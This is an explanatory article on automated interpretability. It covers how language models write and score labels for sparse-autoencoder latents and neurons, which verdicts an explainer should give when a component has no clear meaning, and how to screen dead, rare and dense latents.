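# When automated explainers should say that a model component has no clear meaning

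## How language models write labels for parts of other models

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe what the internal parts of another respond to or do. Any part that someone wants described is called a component, and the short description written for it is called a label. Researchers began automating this work because models have far too many components for people to read by hand. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that one collection usually contains 16,384 to 262,144 components, while studies that depend on people reading them tend to stop at around a hundred. People use labels to search a model for a concept, change its behavior or audit it for safety problems. Some components have a plain meaning, but others may have none that anyone can put into words, and most labeling systems produce labels for those too.

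### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post for general readers, explains that between the input and output words there are only long lists of numbers, called activations. Each layer produces a new list for every token. A neuron is a unit that produces one number in the list, and that number is high on some tokens and low on others.

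Researchers can sometimes find out what a neuron does by collecting the text that activates it strongly and looking for what the passages share. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model for which this method fails, because the neuron responds to Korean text, scholarly citations, English conversations and the HTTP requests that browsers send to websites. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, or direction in the space of activations. These combinations seldom interfere with one another because most concepts are absent from most text.

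Bricken and colleagues also give a small calculation in which a neuron ends up with two meanings even without superposition. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must handle four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron switches on only for A, the model predicts perfectly in that case and otherwise splits its probability equally among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it switches on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training favors the second arrangement because its loss is lower. A neuron can therefore be useful to the model without having a single meaning, and even careful study of such a neuron will not reveal one.

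### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are directions and neurons are mixtures of them, it makes sense to look for the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions out of a large set. Kim and colleagues write its two halves as follows. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}),$$

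and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from the result:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The SAE learns the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The list $f$ is much longer than $x$, and each entry in $f$ is one latent (many papers say "feature"). Typically, fewer than 1 percent of the latents are active, meaning above zero, on a given token. Each latent's direction is one column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and an active latent adds its direction to the sum in proportion to its activation.

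Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE to minimize the gap between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the total activation of the latents. Other designs limit how many latents can be active at once. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained SAEs with 1,048,576 latents each, of which at most 100 may be active on a token. Neither training objective includes a term for meaning. Sparsity encourages each latent to stand for one concept, and often it does, but a latent that helps the reconstruction will survive training whether or not a person could say what it is for. Because nobody specified the latents in advance, there are no known correct labels to check a new label against.

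### From activating text to a label

The standard pipeline is easiest to follow with a single example, here an invented latent that is active on words for cancelling a planned event. The procedure and quantities come from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025).

The researcher first runs the model and the SAE over about 10 million tokens of web text and records every place where the latent is above zero. The matching passages include "organizers scrapped the parade", "the match was called off" and "her flight was cancelled". The software picks 40 excerpts of 32 tokens from these passages, puts delimiters around the active tokens and lists the strength of each activation. It then sends the excerpts and activation strengths to the explainer, the language model that writes the label, and instructs it to state briefly what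 the marked words have in common. For the invented latent, a good explainer would write something like "words for calling off a planned event".

The label depends heavily on which 40 excerpts the explainer gets. If the strongest activations all come from sports reports, an explainer given only those may answer "postponed matches", which is too narrow. Paulo and colleagues found this problem with a real latent. From its strongest examples, the explainer wrote a label about buffers that separate or protect things. When the sample covered the whole range of activations, it also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the resulting label predicted the latent's behavior considerably better. For another latent, the wider sample obscured a pattern about food and leftovers that was clear in the strongest examples, and the explainer wrote a vague label about prepositions and articles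 instead.

The label then goes to a scorer, a language model that uses it to predict where the latent is active in new excerpts. A fair test needs both excerpts that activate the latent and excerpts that do not. EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, illustrated why in a 2024 post with a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A scorer given the label "the word stop" would predict every real activation but also many false ones. With the label "stop after don't", it would make few false predictions but miss the activations after "won't".

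Simulation is one of three common tests of a label. The scorer uses the label to predict how strongly the component will activate on each token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no correlation.

In detection, the scorer gets whole, unmarked passages and predicts whether the component is active anywhere in each one. Given the invented label, it should accept "the council shelved its fireworks" and reject "the council met on Tuesday".

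In fuzzing, every passage has some tokens marked. In some passages these are the tokens that activate the component, and in others they are the wrong ones. The scorer uses the label to decide which passages are marked correctly. Fuzzing checks whether a label identifies the right tokens, while detection checks whether it identifies the right kind of passage.

Detection and fuzzing scores are the fraction of answers that are correct. In experiments by Paulo and colleagues, randomly assigned labels had a median score of 0.51 on both tests, about what guessing would give. Labels from the pipeline had medians of 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing. All three tests miss some kinds of error, and they sometimes give conflicting results for the same label.

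### From neurons to millions of latents

The pipeline began at OpenAI in May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). According to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, OpenAI's team ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2, showed GPT-4 the five excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly, and scored the labels by simulation.

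OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8 and that the vast majority of labels scored badly. It suggested that some neurons might represent many concepts at once, and that others might represent a single concept that people have no word for. It still published a label for every neuron. Lee and colleagues then tried four simpler prompts. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the average simulation score on randomly chosen neurons was about 0.12 with the old prompt and with each of the new ones. They attributed the original method's failures partly to neurons that have no simple function and partly to the method missing functions that exist. A low score does not show which of these is the cause, but a system has to distinguish them to decide correctly when to decline to give a label.

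Paulo and colleagues found that labels for SAE latents score significantly higher than labels for neurons. But SAEs also greatly increased the number of components to label, which made scoring by simulation too expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents with a 70-billion-parameter open model would cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing, and between $3,600 and $18,700 for simulation, depending on the variant. Writing the labels cost only about $200 per million latents. At that price, there is little reason to label only some of them.

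### Explainers that read a single activation

A newer kind of explainer, the activation explainer, does not use a collection of examples. It is a language model trained to take one or a few activations as input and describe their content in words. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) names two representative methods, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs on LatentQA, a task from 2024 in which a model answers questions about activations. The user writes a prompt that contains a question and some placeholder tokens. In an early layer of the oracle, at each placeholder, the software adds the activation under study, $v$, to the oracle's own activation $h$, after scaling it to the same length:

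$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The oracle then answers in ordinary text. It learned to do so from about a million examples with known answers. These included questions about a chatbot's system prompt, yes-or-no questions about a text, and guesses at the words just before or after the activation. In one test, the researchers applied it to 20 models, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method.

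*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained mostly without known answers, which are available only for some kinds of question. The system has two language models: a verbalizer that turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and a reconstructor that tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Both are trained to reduce the squared error of the rebuilt activation, so the text has to carry information about the original, but it need not be true. The reconstructions capture 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations, yet the paragraphs make false claims about the input at a substantial rate. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions. The paragraphs were right about broad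 themes more often than about details.

The two families of explainer overlap. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a language model that receives the decoder direction of an SAE latent and writes a label from it without seeing any activating text. The model was trained on filtered labels from an existing public collection, so its labels may well share that collection's tendencies. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) point out in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* that activation explainers also answer without any measure of confidence.

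### A label for every component

Explainers are nearly always asked to state what a component means, whatever the evidence. Paulo and colleagues instruct their explainer to end its response with the formatted interpretation and tell it that it need not mention uninformative examples. They expect that some latents will be hard to describe simply, and they write that the pipeline should produce a label with a poor score for these. Because the score is the only warning, a reader who sees the label without it can't tell that the latent was hard to describe.

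Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts labels for the components of many models, has an example of an explainer failing to find a clear pattern. The component comes from a transcoder, a close relative of the SAE, for Google's Gemma 3 27B. The tokens that activate it most include "Lookout", "something", "locked", "time", "DIAG" and "alan", which comes from an Arabic greeting. The explainer, a small Gemini model, had to find a pattern and express it in 3 to 20 words. Its output describes the tokens as diverse, proposes a key word plus its expected continuation as the pattern, describes the continuations as diverse too, and breaks off while reconsidering. The site stored all of this text as the label. A better explainer might have found a pattern, though the component is active so rarely that the site's figure for its frequency rounds to zero. Readers won't mistake this text for a finding,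 but a label can look finished even when it has no clear connection to the text beside it. In Neuronpedia's list of recent output from the same explainer, the label "study what" appears beside an excerpt about a restaurant in Modena.

Fluent labels can be wrong even when there is a pattern to find. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a latent that is active on the word "Hates" in film titles. A baseline explainer had labeled it "third-person singular verbs". That label fits the word's grammar, but it was wrong, because texts written to match it did not activate the latent. When a component has no pattern, any specific label is false.

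An explainer can also conclude too early that a component has no clear meaning. EleutherAI describes a latent that is active on function words and punctuation with nothing in common. The explainer could infer little from this text alone. After it was given a list of the tokens that the latent makes more likely as the model's next word, including "her", "she" and "herself", it correctly linked the latent to female pronouns.

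A few recent systems allow the answer that a component has no clear meaning. Kim and colleagues have a category called "noisy activation" for latents whose examples share no coherent pattern, but people and a classifier assign it after several explainers have written their labels. Zhuo and colleagues tell the explainer in its prompt that it may answer "Uninterpretable" and that "forced labels are worse than honest abstention". The explainer must give that same answer whether the evidence is too thin or is plentiful but contradictory.

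## The verdicts an explainer should be able to give

An explainer that answers "Uninterpretable" for both thin and contradictory evidence conflates two findings. "I cannot tell" describes the evidence or the explainer's skill, while "There is no shared pattern" is a claim about the component that a single good label would refute. A pipeline should return to an undetermined component with more text or a better explainer. If a component has no pattern, there is reason to stop looking and perhaps to suspect a fault in the SAE. If a pipeline merges the two verdicts and reports that a fifth of the latents are uninterpretable, nobody can tell whether the SAE is poor or the sample was small.

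A system that allows for doubt at one stage can discard it at a later one. Kim and colleagues let reviewers mark a latent "Unsure", but their last stage gives every latent a definite category.

### Units that early vision work left unlabeled

Researchers were leaving components unlabeled before language models wrote the labels. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, matched the units of image-recognition networks against a fixed list of 1,197 concepts, such as colors, textures, objects and scenes. They used a collection of images in which the pixels showing each concept were already marked. For each unit, the software highlighted the 0.5 percent of image locations where activation was highest. It then compared the highlighted area $M$ with the area $L$ marked for a concept, using a ratio called intersection over union:

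$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}.$$

A unit's label was the concept with the highest ratio, but only if that ratio was above 0.04. Units below the threshold did not count as detectors of any concept.

The 0.04 cutoff looks low. If a unit highlights 100 pixels, a concept covers 160 and the two share 10, the ratio is 10/250, or exactly 0.04, although 90 of the 100 highlighted pixels show something else. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes the threshold as surprisingly low and unexplained, and adds that few units pass it even in the network reported as most interpretable. But the ratio also penalizes differences in size. A unit that highlights 0.5 percent of the pixels, all of them inside a concept covering 10 percent, scores only 0.05. A unit with a low score can also be a useful detector. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding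 the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, kept the 4 percent cutoff and described a unit whose overlap with airplanes was 9 percent. Its peak activation alone distinguished airplanes from other objects in a separate image collection with 85.6 percent balanced accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

It was less clear what the lack of a label meant. The 2017 paper acknowledges that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept missing from the list, so an unlabeled unit was only known to have no match on that list. A comparison with human descriptions suggests how much the list missed. For *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), people wrote short descriptions of each unit in an image classifier, and raters judged whether the descriptions were valid. In the first layer, 57 of 96 units had a valid description.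 A second group of raters accepted 82 percent of the human descriptions for those units, but only 37 percent of the automatic labels. In the fifth layer, they accepted 91 percent of the human descriptions and 71 percent of the automatic labels. The list had too few words for the simple colors and textures of the first layer. People could not describe every unit either, and raters confirmed no description for 62 of the 256 units in the fifth layer.

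Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, enlarged the vocabulary by joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. One unit labeled "bullring", with an overlap of 0.05, turned out to detect sports fields in general, except football fields, and the longer formula raised its overlap to 0.17. Another unit's best short formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which reads like a list of unrelated things. Its images all showed vertical rails, but the vocabulary had no concept for those.

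Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 69 percent had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31 percent responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Of the 88 meaningful units, 28 were like the rail detector in that they had a visual pattern that the words in the formula did not reveal, so anyone judging by the formulas alone could easily have called them incoherent. Mu and Andreas suggest that the remaining unexplained behavior may come from mistakes by the unit, concepts missing from the list, or noisy activations, and only noisy activations come close to an absence of pattern.

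*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) lists reliance on a fixed set of concepts as one limit of early methods. An explainer that writes free text doesn't need such a set, but it also has no built-in threshold below which a component goes unlabeled, so someone has to add one.

### Six verdicts and their follow-up

The table lists six verdicts, with invented examples. A pipeline doesn't need all six, but its designers should decide which to record, because the verdicts lead to different follow-up work.

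| Verdict | Example | Evidence that would establish it | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data | A latent is active in four excerpts, three of them about sailing | Too few excerpts or sources to test a label on new text | Collect more text and keep the component in the queue |
| No shared pattern | A latent is active in 500 varied excerpts, on a comma in a recipe, "Tuesday", half a surname and so on | No label from several explainers predicts activation on new text, and neither grouping the excerpts nor intervening on the model reveals a pattern | Leave it unlabeled; if there are many such latents, retrain the SAE |
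| Several unrelated patterns | A latent is active on chess openings and on baking soda | The excerpts form groups, and each group's label predicts activation on new text | Split the label |
| A pattern in what the component causes | A latent is active on unrelated words, and makes a unit of length more likely as the next word | Amplifying the latent produces units of length after unrelated prompts | Test by intervention and label the effect |
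| A role that depends on position or context | A latent is active on the third item of any list | Moving the same word within a passage switches the latent on and off | Test controlled texts and label the condition |
| A true label that is too broad | The label is "legal text", but the latent is active only on judges' names in citations | Other legal text does not activate the latent | Narrow the label; if two latents divide one concept arbitrarily, retrain the SAE |

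**Too little data.** A large sample can still be too little if it all comes from one source. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most activated one neuron of BERT, an older language model. The sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described characters pulling objects out of pockets and bags. Any one collection would have supported a confident label, but across four collections the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

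A component that is never active may also just not have been tested on the right text. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) built prompts for latents that had shown no activity in a public database. The prompts activated 62 percent of these latents in SAEs trained on the residual stream, the running total that passes between layers, and 9.1 percent in SAEs trained on the MLP layers, where the model's neurons are.

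**No shared pattern** is the hardest verdict to establish, because an explainer may find no pattern only because it looked for the wrong kind. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 labels from EleutherAI's pipeline by hand and found one latent labeled "short substrings" that was really active on tokens ending in "u". An explainer looking only for shared meaning could have declared that latent incoherent.

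The opposite mistake, seeing a pattern where there is none, is also common. Bolukbasi and colleagues mixed in sets of ten random sentences without telling the annotators which sets they were. Both annotators found a pattern in 14 percent of the random sets, and they disagreed about another 38 percent. One reader's opinion is therefore weak evidence either way, and the verdict needs several explainers and a test on new text.

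**Several unrelated patterns.** *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a way to give one component several labels. PRISM samples 1,000 excerpts from the top 1 percent of the component's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model label each cluster. If the five labels differ greatly, the component counts as polysemantic. One GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had marked as possibly having a single meaning received labels about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

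However, the method always makes five clusters, so a component with no pattern would also get five dissimilar labels and look polysemantic. In a control experiment, the researchers filled the clusters with random sentences. They measured how often text written to match a label activated the neuron more strongly than ordinary text did, where 0.5 is chance. The best of the five labels still averaged 0.68, compared with 0.85 for real clusters, partly because the best of five guesses tends to beat chance. The mean over all five labels was 0.54, compared with 0.65 for real clusters. Before splitting a label, a pipeline should check that each part predicts activation by itself. If none does, the component belongs under "no shared pattern". *SAGE* (2025) includes such checks in the labeling. Its agent proposes several explanations for a latent, tests each against the SAE, and revises them based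 on the results.

An explainer should be able to report a pattern in what a component causes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a latent that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. Amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these findings suggest that the latent promotes the idea of war in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither finding would show alone. In a sample of 100 latents, the description based on activating text was similar to the one based on output for 41 latents and had no clear relation to it for 13. For the other 46, the output-based description added another aspect or was more general.

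To test a label of this kind, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplify the latent while the model continues an open-ended prompt such as "I think", then do the same with two random latents. A judge model picks which of the three sets of text fits the label, so a random guess is right a third of the time. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that amplifying a latent too much produces gibberish. They also judged that 7 of their 50 latents were better described by their effect on output, an effect the labels had missed.

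A label that fits the text activating a component is weak evidence about the component's effects. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treats fit and effect as separate claims and finds little or no causal evidence for even GPT-4's most confident labels for GPT-2 XL neurons. Bau and colleagues (2020) found stronger causal evidence for labels in a vision model. When they switched off the four units most important for recognizing ski resorts, which detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, accuracy on that class fell from 81.4 to 64.0 percent.

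**A role that depends on position or context.** The same 2020 study switched on 20 "door" units in a network that generates pictures of churches. A door appeared in reasonable spots, such as where a window had been, but not on a tree or in the sky. Someone who tried only the sky would have concluded that the units do nothing. In language models, Zhuo and colleagues similarly found a group of latents that are active only at particular positions within an algorithm, so their common theme was barely readable in a word cloud. An explainer needs the surrounding passage to find such a role, and even then may struggle to put it into words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect the same difficulty in describing positional latents by the words those latents promote.

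**A label can be true but too broad.** Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, give the example of a latent for the expression "under someone's belt" with the label "belt". The label looks right when checked against the activating text, which contains the word "belt". The error appears only when a language model writes new sentences about belts and they don't activate the latent. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, look for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the latent, because these expose broad labels better than random text does.

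Sometimes no narrower label exists. Kim and colleagues describe pairs of latents that could split mathematical terms between them with no discernible boundary. The label "mathematical terms" would then fit both latents without distinguishing them. Rewriting the label would not help, because the problem is how the SAE divided the concept.

### Is incoherence in the component or in the explainer?

An experiment in *Network Dissection* supports treating incoherence as a property of the component. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer held the same information, since a later layer could undo the rotation, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80 percent. The list of concepts, the images and the threshold were unchanged, so the difference had to come from the units.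 There is also some evidence that people and language models agree about which latents are coherent. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.85 between their scores on a test for shared patterns, and no sign that models find convoluted patterns that people miss.

The opposing case starts from the fact that any set of excerpts has some description, even if it is only a list of the excerpts. "No pattern" must therefore mean no pattern that is short and natural in the available vocabulary. The rail detector seemed incoherent until someone looked at the pictures. OpenAI has suggested that some neurons represent concepts people have no word for, so human vocabulary may be too limited as well. The explainer's skill also matters. Puri and colleagues had six models label latents from the same SAE, then measured whether text written from a label activated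 the latent. The average score rose from 0.39 with the weakest model, a Llama with one billion parameters, to 0.61 with GPT-4o, even though the latents were no more coherent for GPT-4o.

The rotation result is also less general than it appears. Bolukbasi and colleagues report that both annotators found patterns in 82 percent of the sets of top sentences for random directions in BERT, compared with 80 percent for neurons. They attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the top ten in almost any direction resemble one another. At least in BERT, then, a pattern in a component's top sentences does not show that the component is more meaningful than a random direction.

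Coherence depends on both the component and whoever is describing it. Rotating the components while keeping the vocabulary fixed can show what the components contribute, and giving the same components to a stronger explainer can show what the explainer contributes. A single failed attempt at a label can't separate the two, so a pipeline should record it as "no pattern found", together with the explainer, the number of excerpts and the sources of the text. The stronger verdict, "no shared pattern", is justified only once better explainers and more varied text have stopped turning up labels that work.

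## Screening dead, rare and dense components

A pipeline can sort components by how often they are active before it calls an explainer. This takes almost no extra compute, because the run that collects excerpts also gives each latent's frequency, the share of tokens on which it is active. Dead latents are never or almost never active, so an explainer has virtually no excerpts to work from. Rare latents are active on too few passages for anyone to check a label. Dense latents are active on more than 10 percent of tokens, so almost any passage activates them.

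Researchers use very different cutoffs for dead latents. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, counted a latent as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives one activation per 10,000 tokens as the typical cutoff. A latent that activates on one token in 20,000 is dead by the second standard, yet it would activate on about 500 tokens in a 10-million-token sample, more than enough for an explainer that reads 40 excerpts. A screen should therefore record the number of activations and the sample size as well as the verdict.

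A latent that never activates in a sample may not be dead. If a latent is active on a share $p$ of tokens, and tokens are independent, the chance of seeing no activation in $N$ tokens is $(1-p)^N$. This chance falls below 5 percent once $p$ is more than about $3/N$, so seeing none in 10 million tokens rules out frequencies above roughly 3 in 10 million. Real activations cluster in particular documents, which weakens this evidence. For example, a latent for Icelandic grammar could be active throughout a few texts that the sample lacks. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, reports that some latents it had counted as dead were still active occasionally.

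### Why latents die

Training changes a latent's encoder weights only through inputs on which the latent is active, so a latent that is never active stays dead. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) investigates why so many latents start out dead. With identical settings, almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72 percent were dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures.

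The explanation begins with the number that the encoder computes for latent $i$ before ReLU sets negative values to zero. If $w_i$ is the latent's encoder direction and $\mu$ is the average activation of the model, this number has two parts:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu).$$

Part of the activation is the same for every input, and only the rest depends on the text. Suppose one entry in the activation is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent with a weight of +0.01 on that entry gets a constant boost of 10 and is active on every input, while a latent with a weight of −0.01 gets a constant penalty of 10 and is never active. The same offset can therefore create both dead latents and latents that are always on before training begins.

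Simon and colleagues measure the size of the offset relative to the variation as $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ holds the standard deviation of each entry. They derive the share of latents that ReLU keeps permanently at zero at the start of training:

$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi(-C/\gamma).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $C$ is about 4.26 for a check on 100,000 inputs. The formula predicts that about one latent in 100,000 is dead at the start when $\gamma = 1$, and about 20 percent when $\gamma = 5$. The share approaches half as $\gamma$ grows, because about half of all random directions point away from the mean. It can be far higher in SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest activations, because the latents best aligned with the mean are kept on every input. With $k = 64$ and 8,192 latents, up to 99.2 percent can be dead at the start. Across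 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ predicted initial death rates well, with rank correlations of 0.82 for deaths caused by the ReLU and 0.89 for deaths caused by keeping only the top $k$.

Some of these latents revive during training, but slowly when the offset is large. Subtracting the mean activation beforehand cut the initial share of dead latents on AlphaFold3 from 98 percent to under 5 percent. It did not help enough with Evo1, a genomic model in which four directions hold 99 percent of the variance. In that model, 58 percent of latents were still dead after training.

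A latent that died for this reason is not evidence about which concepts the model has, so it should get neither a label nor a verdict of "no shared pattern". A high share of dead latents does matter for the SAE, because each live latent must then cover more concepts. On the protein model ESM3, an SAE with 2,048 latents and a subtracted mean captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while one with 8,192 latents and no mean subtraction captured 73. When many latents are dead, it makes more sense to retrain the SAE than to label the live ones.

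Reported shares of dead latents have fallen, though not everywhere. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues found roughly 2 percent dead latents in an SAE with 1 million latents, 35 percent with 4 million and 65 percent with 34 million. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports up to 90 percent without countermeasures, and 7 percent for OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4. Almost all SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection for seven Qwen models, have a negligible number of dead latents. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with no dead latents on every language model they tried.

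Other recent results show that the share of dead latents depends heavily on training. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports 29 percent dead latents in an SAE for Gemini's text embeddings. An auxiliary loss, which trains dead latents to reconstruct what the others miss, reduced that to 38 of 9,216. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports about 20 percent for standard SAEs with 4,096 latents and almost none with its own training method. But *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) reports 77.4 percent in one comparison of standard SAEs, despite an auxiliary loss, and 89.4 percent with three times as many latents. In the paper's main experiment, on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B with 500 million tokens of training, the standard SAE had none. The share varies too much to assume for a new SAE, but counting dead latents takes little compute.

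### How many examples a rare latent needs

Some pipelines set a minimum number of activations. The evaluation settings on Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page, for one Gemma 2 2B SAE, include a "dead latent threshold" of 15. This threshold looks like a convention. There seems to be no study of how a label's reliability grows with the number of examples, though simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate.

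Excerpts used to write a label can't also be used to test it. Excerpts where the latent is inactive are plentiful, so the test is limited by how many active excerpts are left over. Suppose the scorer is right half the time with a worthless label and three-quarters of the time with a typical good one, which is close to the median detection score of 0.74 that Paulo and colleagues found. With 20 test excerpts and a pass mark of 15, about 2 percent of worthless labels pass, but only 62 percent of good ones do. With 40 test excerpts and a pass mark of 27, about 2 percent of worthless labels still pass, but 90 percent of good ones do. If writing the label takes another 40 excerpts, the latent needs about 80 active excerpts in total, or 8 per million tokens in a sample of 10 million.

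A latent that responds to one exact phrase needs fewer excerpts, since a scorer that guesses would get ten out of ten right only once in 1,024 attempts. But if a pipeline screened 10,000 rare latents and all their labels were worthless, about ten labels would still get perfect scores by chance. The excerpts also have to come from varied sources, because BERT's neurons seemed to have a different meaning in each collection of text.

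### What dense latents respond to

Detection also needs passages in which the latent is inactive, and dense latents have few of those. If a latent were active on 10 percent of tokens independently, only about 3 percent of 32-token excerpts would contain no activation. At 30 percent, practically none would. Activations often come in runs, which leaves more inactive passages than this, but detection is still a poor fit for dense latents, even though it works for rare concepts.

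In the most detailed study of dense latents, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) first tested whether SAE training creates these latents by itself. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and zeroed the part of every activation that lay in the subspace spanned by the SAE's dense latents. A new SAE trained on what remained had almost no dense latents. As a control, they removed the subspace of an equally large set of ordinary latents, and the new SAE still developed dense ones. Both results held for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

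So something in the model's activations causes dense latents. The experiment can't show that it is meaningful, because removing a very large but uninformative signal would have the same effect.

Sun and colleagues also found that dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. They gave each latent $i$ a score,

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\bigl(\mathrm{sim}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(i)}, W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(j)}) \cdot \mathrm{sim}(W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(i)}, W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(j)})\bigr),$$

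where sim is the cosine similarity. If both the encoder and decoder directions of two latents are nearly opposite, the two similarities are close to −1 and their product is close to 1. Most latents that were active on more than 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9. Pairs make sense because a latent can't have a negative activation. To represent a quantity that runs in both directions, such as early versus late in a sentence, an SAE needs one latent for each end. An explainer that reads the two separately gets half a scale each time. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, adds that the subspace of these latents recurs when researchers train the SAE again from a different starting point, but the individual latents do not. That is a reason to label the pair or the subspace and not each latent.

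Sun and colleagues then used automated tests to sort the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes. One test uses AUROC, a measure of prediction that equals 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

| Class | What the latent follows | Test for membership |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or whole text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in either direction |
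| Context binding | One of the current text's main topics | Steering shifts the model's output toward the expected topic in more than 75 percent of the cases where the output changes |
| Entropy regulation | How spread out the model's predictions are | More than 20 percent of the encoder weight lies in the ten directions with the least direct effect on the next token |
| Initial letter | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes or most suppresses share a first character |
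| Word class | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to other words | AUROC above 0.75 for predicting the latent from the word class |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 |

An explainer that looks for a shared topic in activating text would miss most of these dense latents. One position latent ignores extra line breaks that the researchers inserted, so it appears to track where a paragraph really begins. The initial-letter latents relate to the first letter of the next token. One of them is active on 16 percent of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. A list of the tokens it promotes shows this pattern, but the passages that activate it would look unrelated.

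Entropy regulation is harder to see because these latents mostly promote tokens that were rare in the training data. The latents write into directions that barely affect the scores of possible next tokens. However, the model rescales its activations before computing those scores, so extra length in one of these directions shrinks the rest of the activation and makes the prediction less certain. When Sun and colleagues removed one pair of these latents, the predictions became more certain, and the effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling fixed. Other latents in these directions had little effect on certainty, so passing the test in the table does not show what a latent does.

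The principal-component latents are the least understood. Sun and colleagues could not interpret most of them from the text. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes one in a different SAE that is active on 20 percent of tokens and has no interpretable meaning at the token level. One method looks for general concepts by finding latents that are active whenever a more specific one is. Under this method, the latent seemed to be the parent of many unrelated concepts just because it was active so often.

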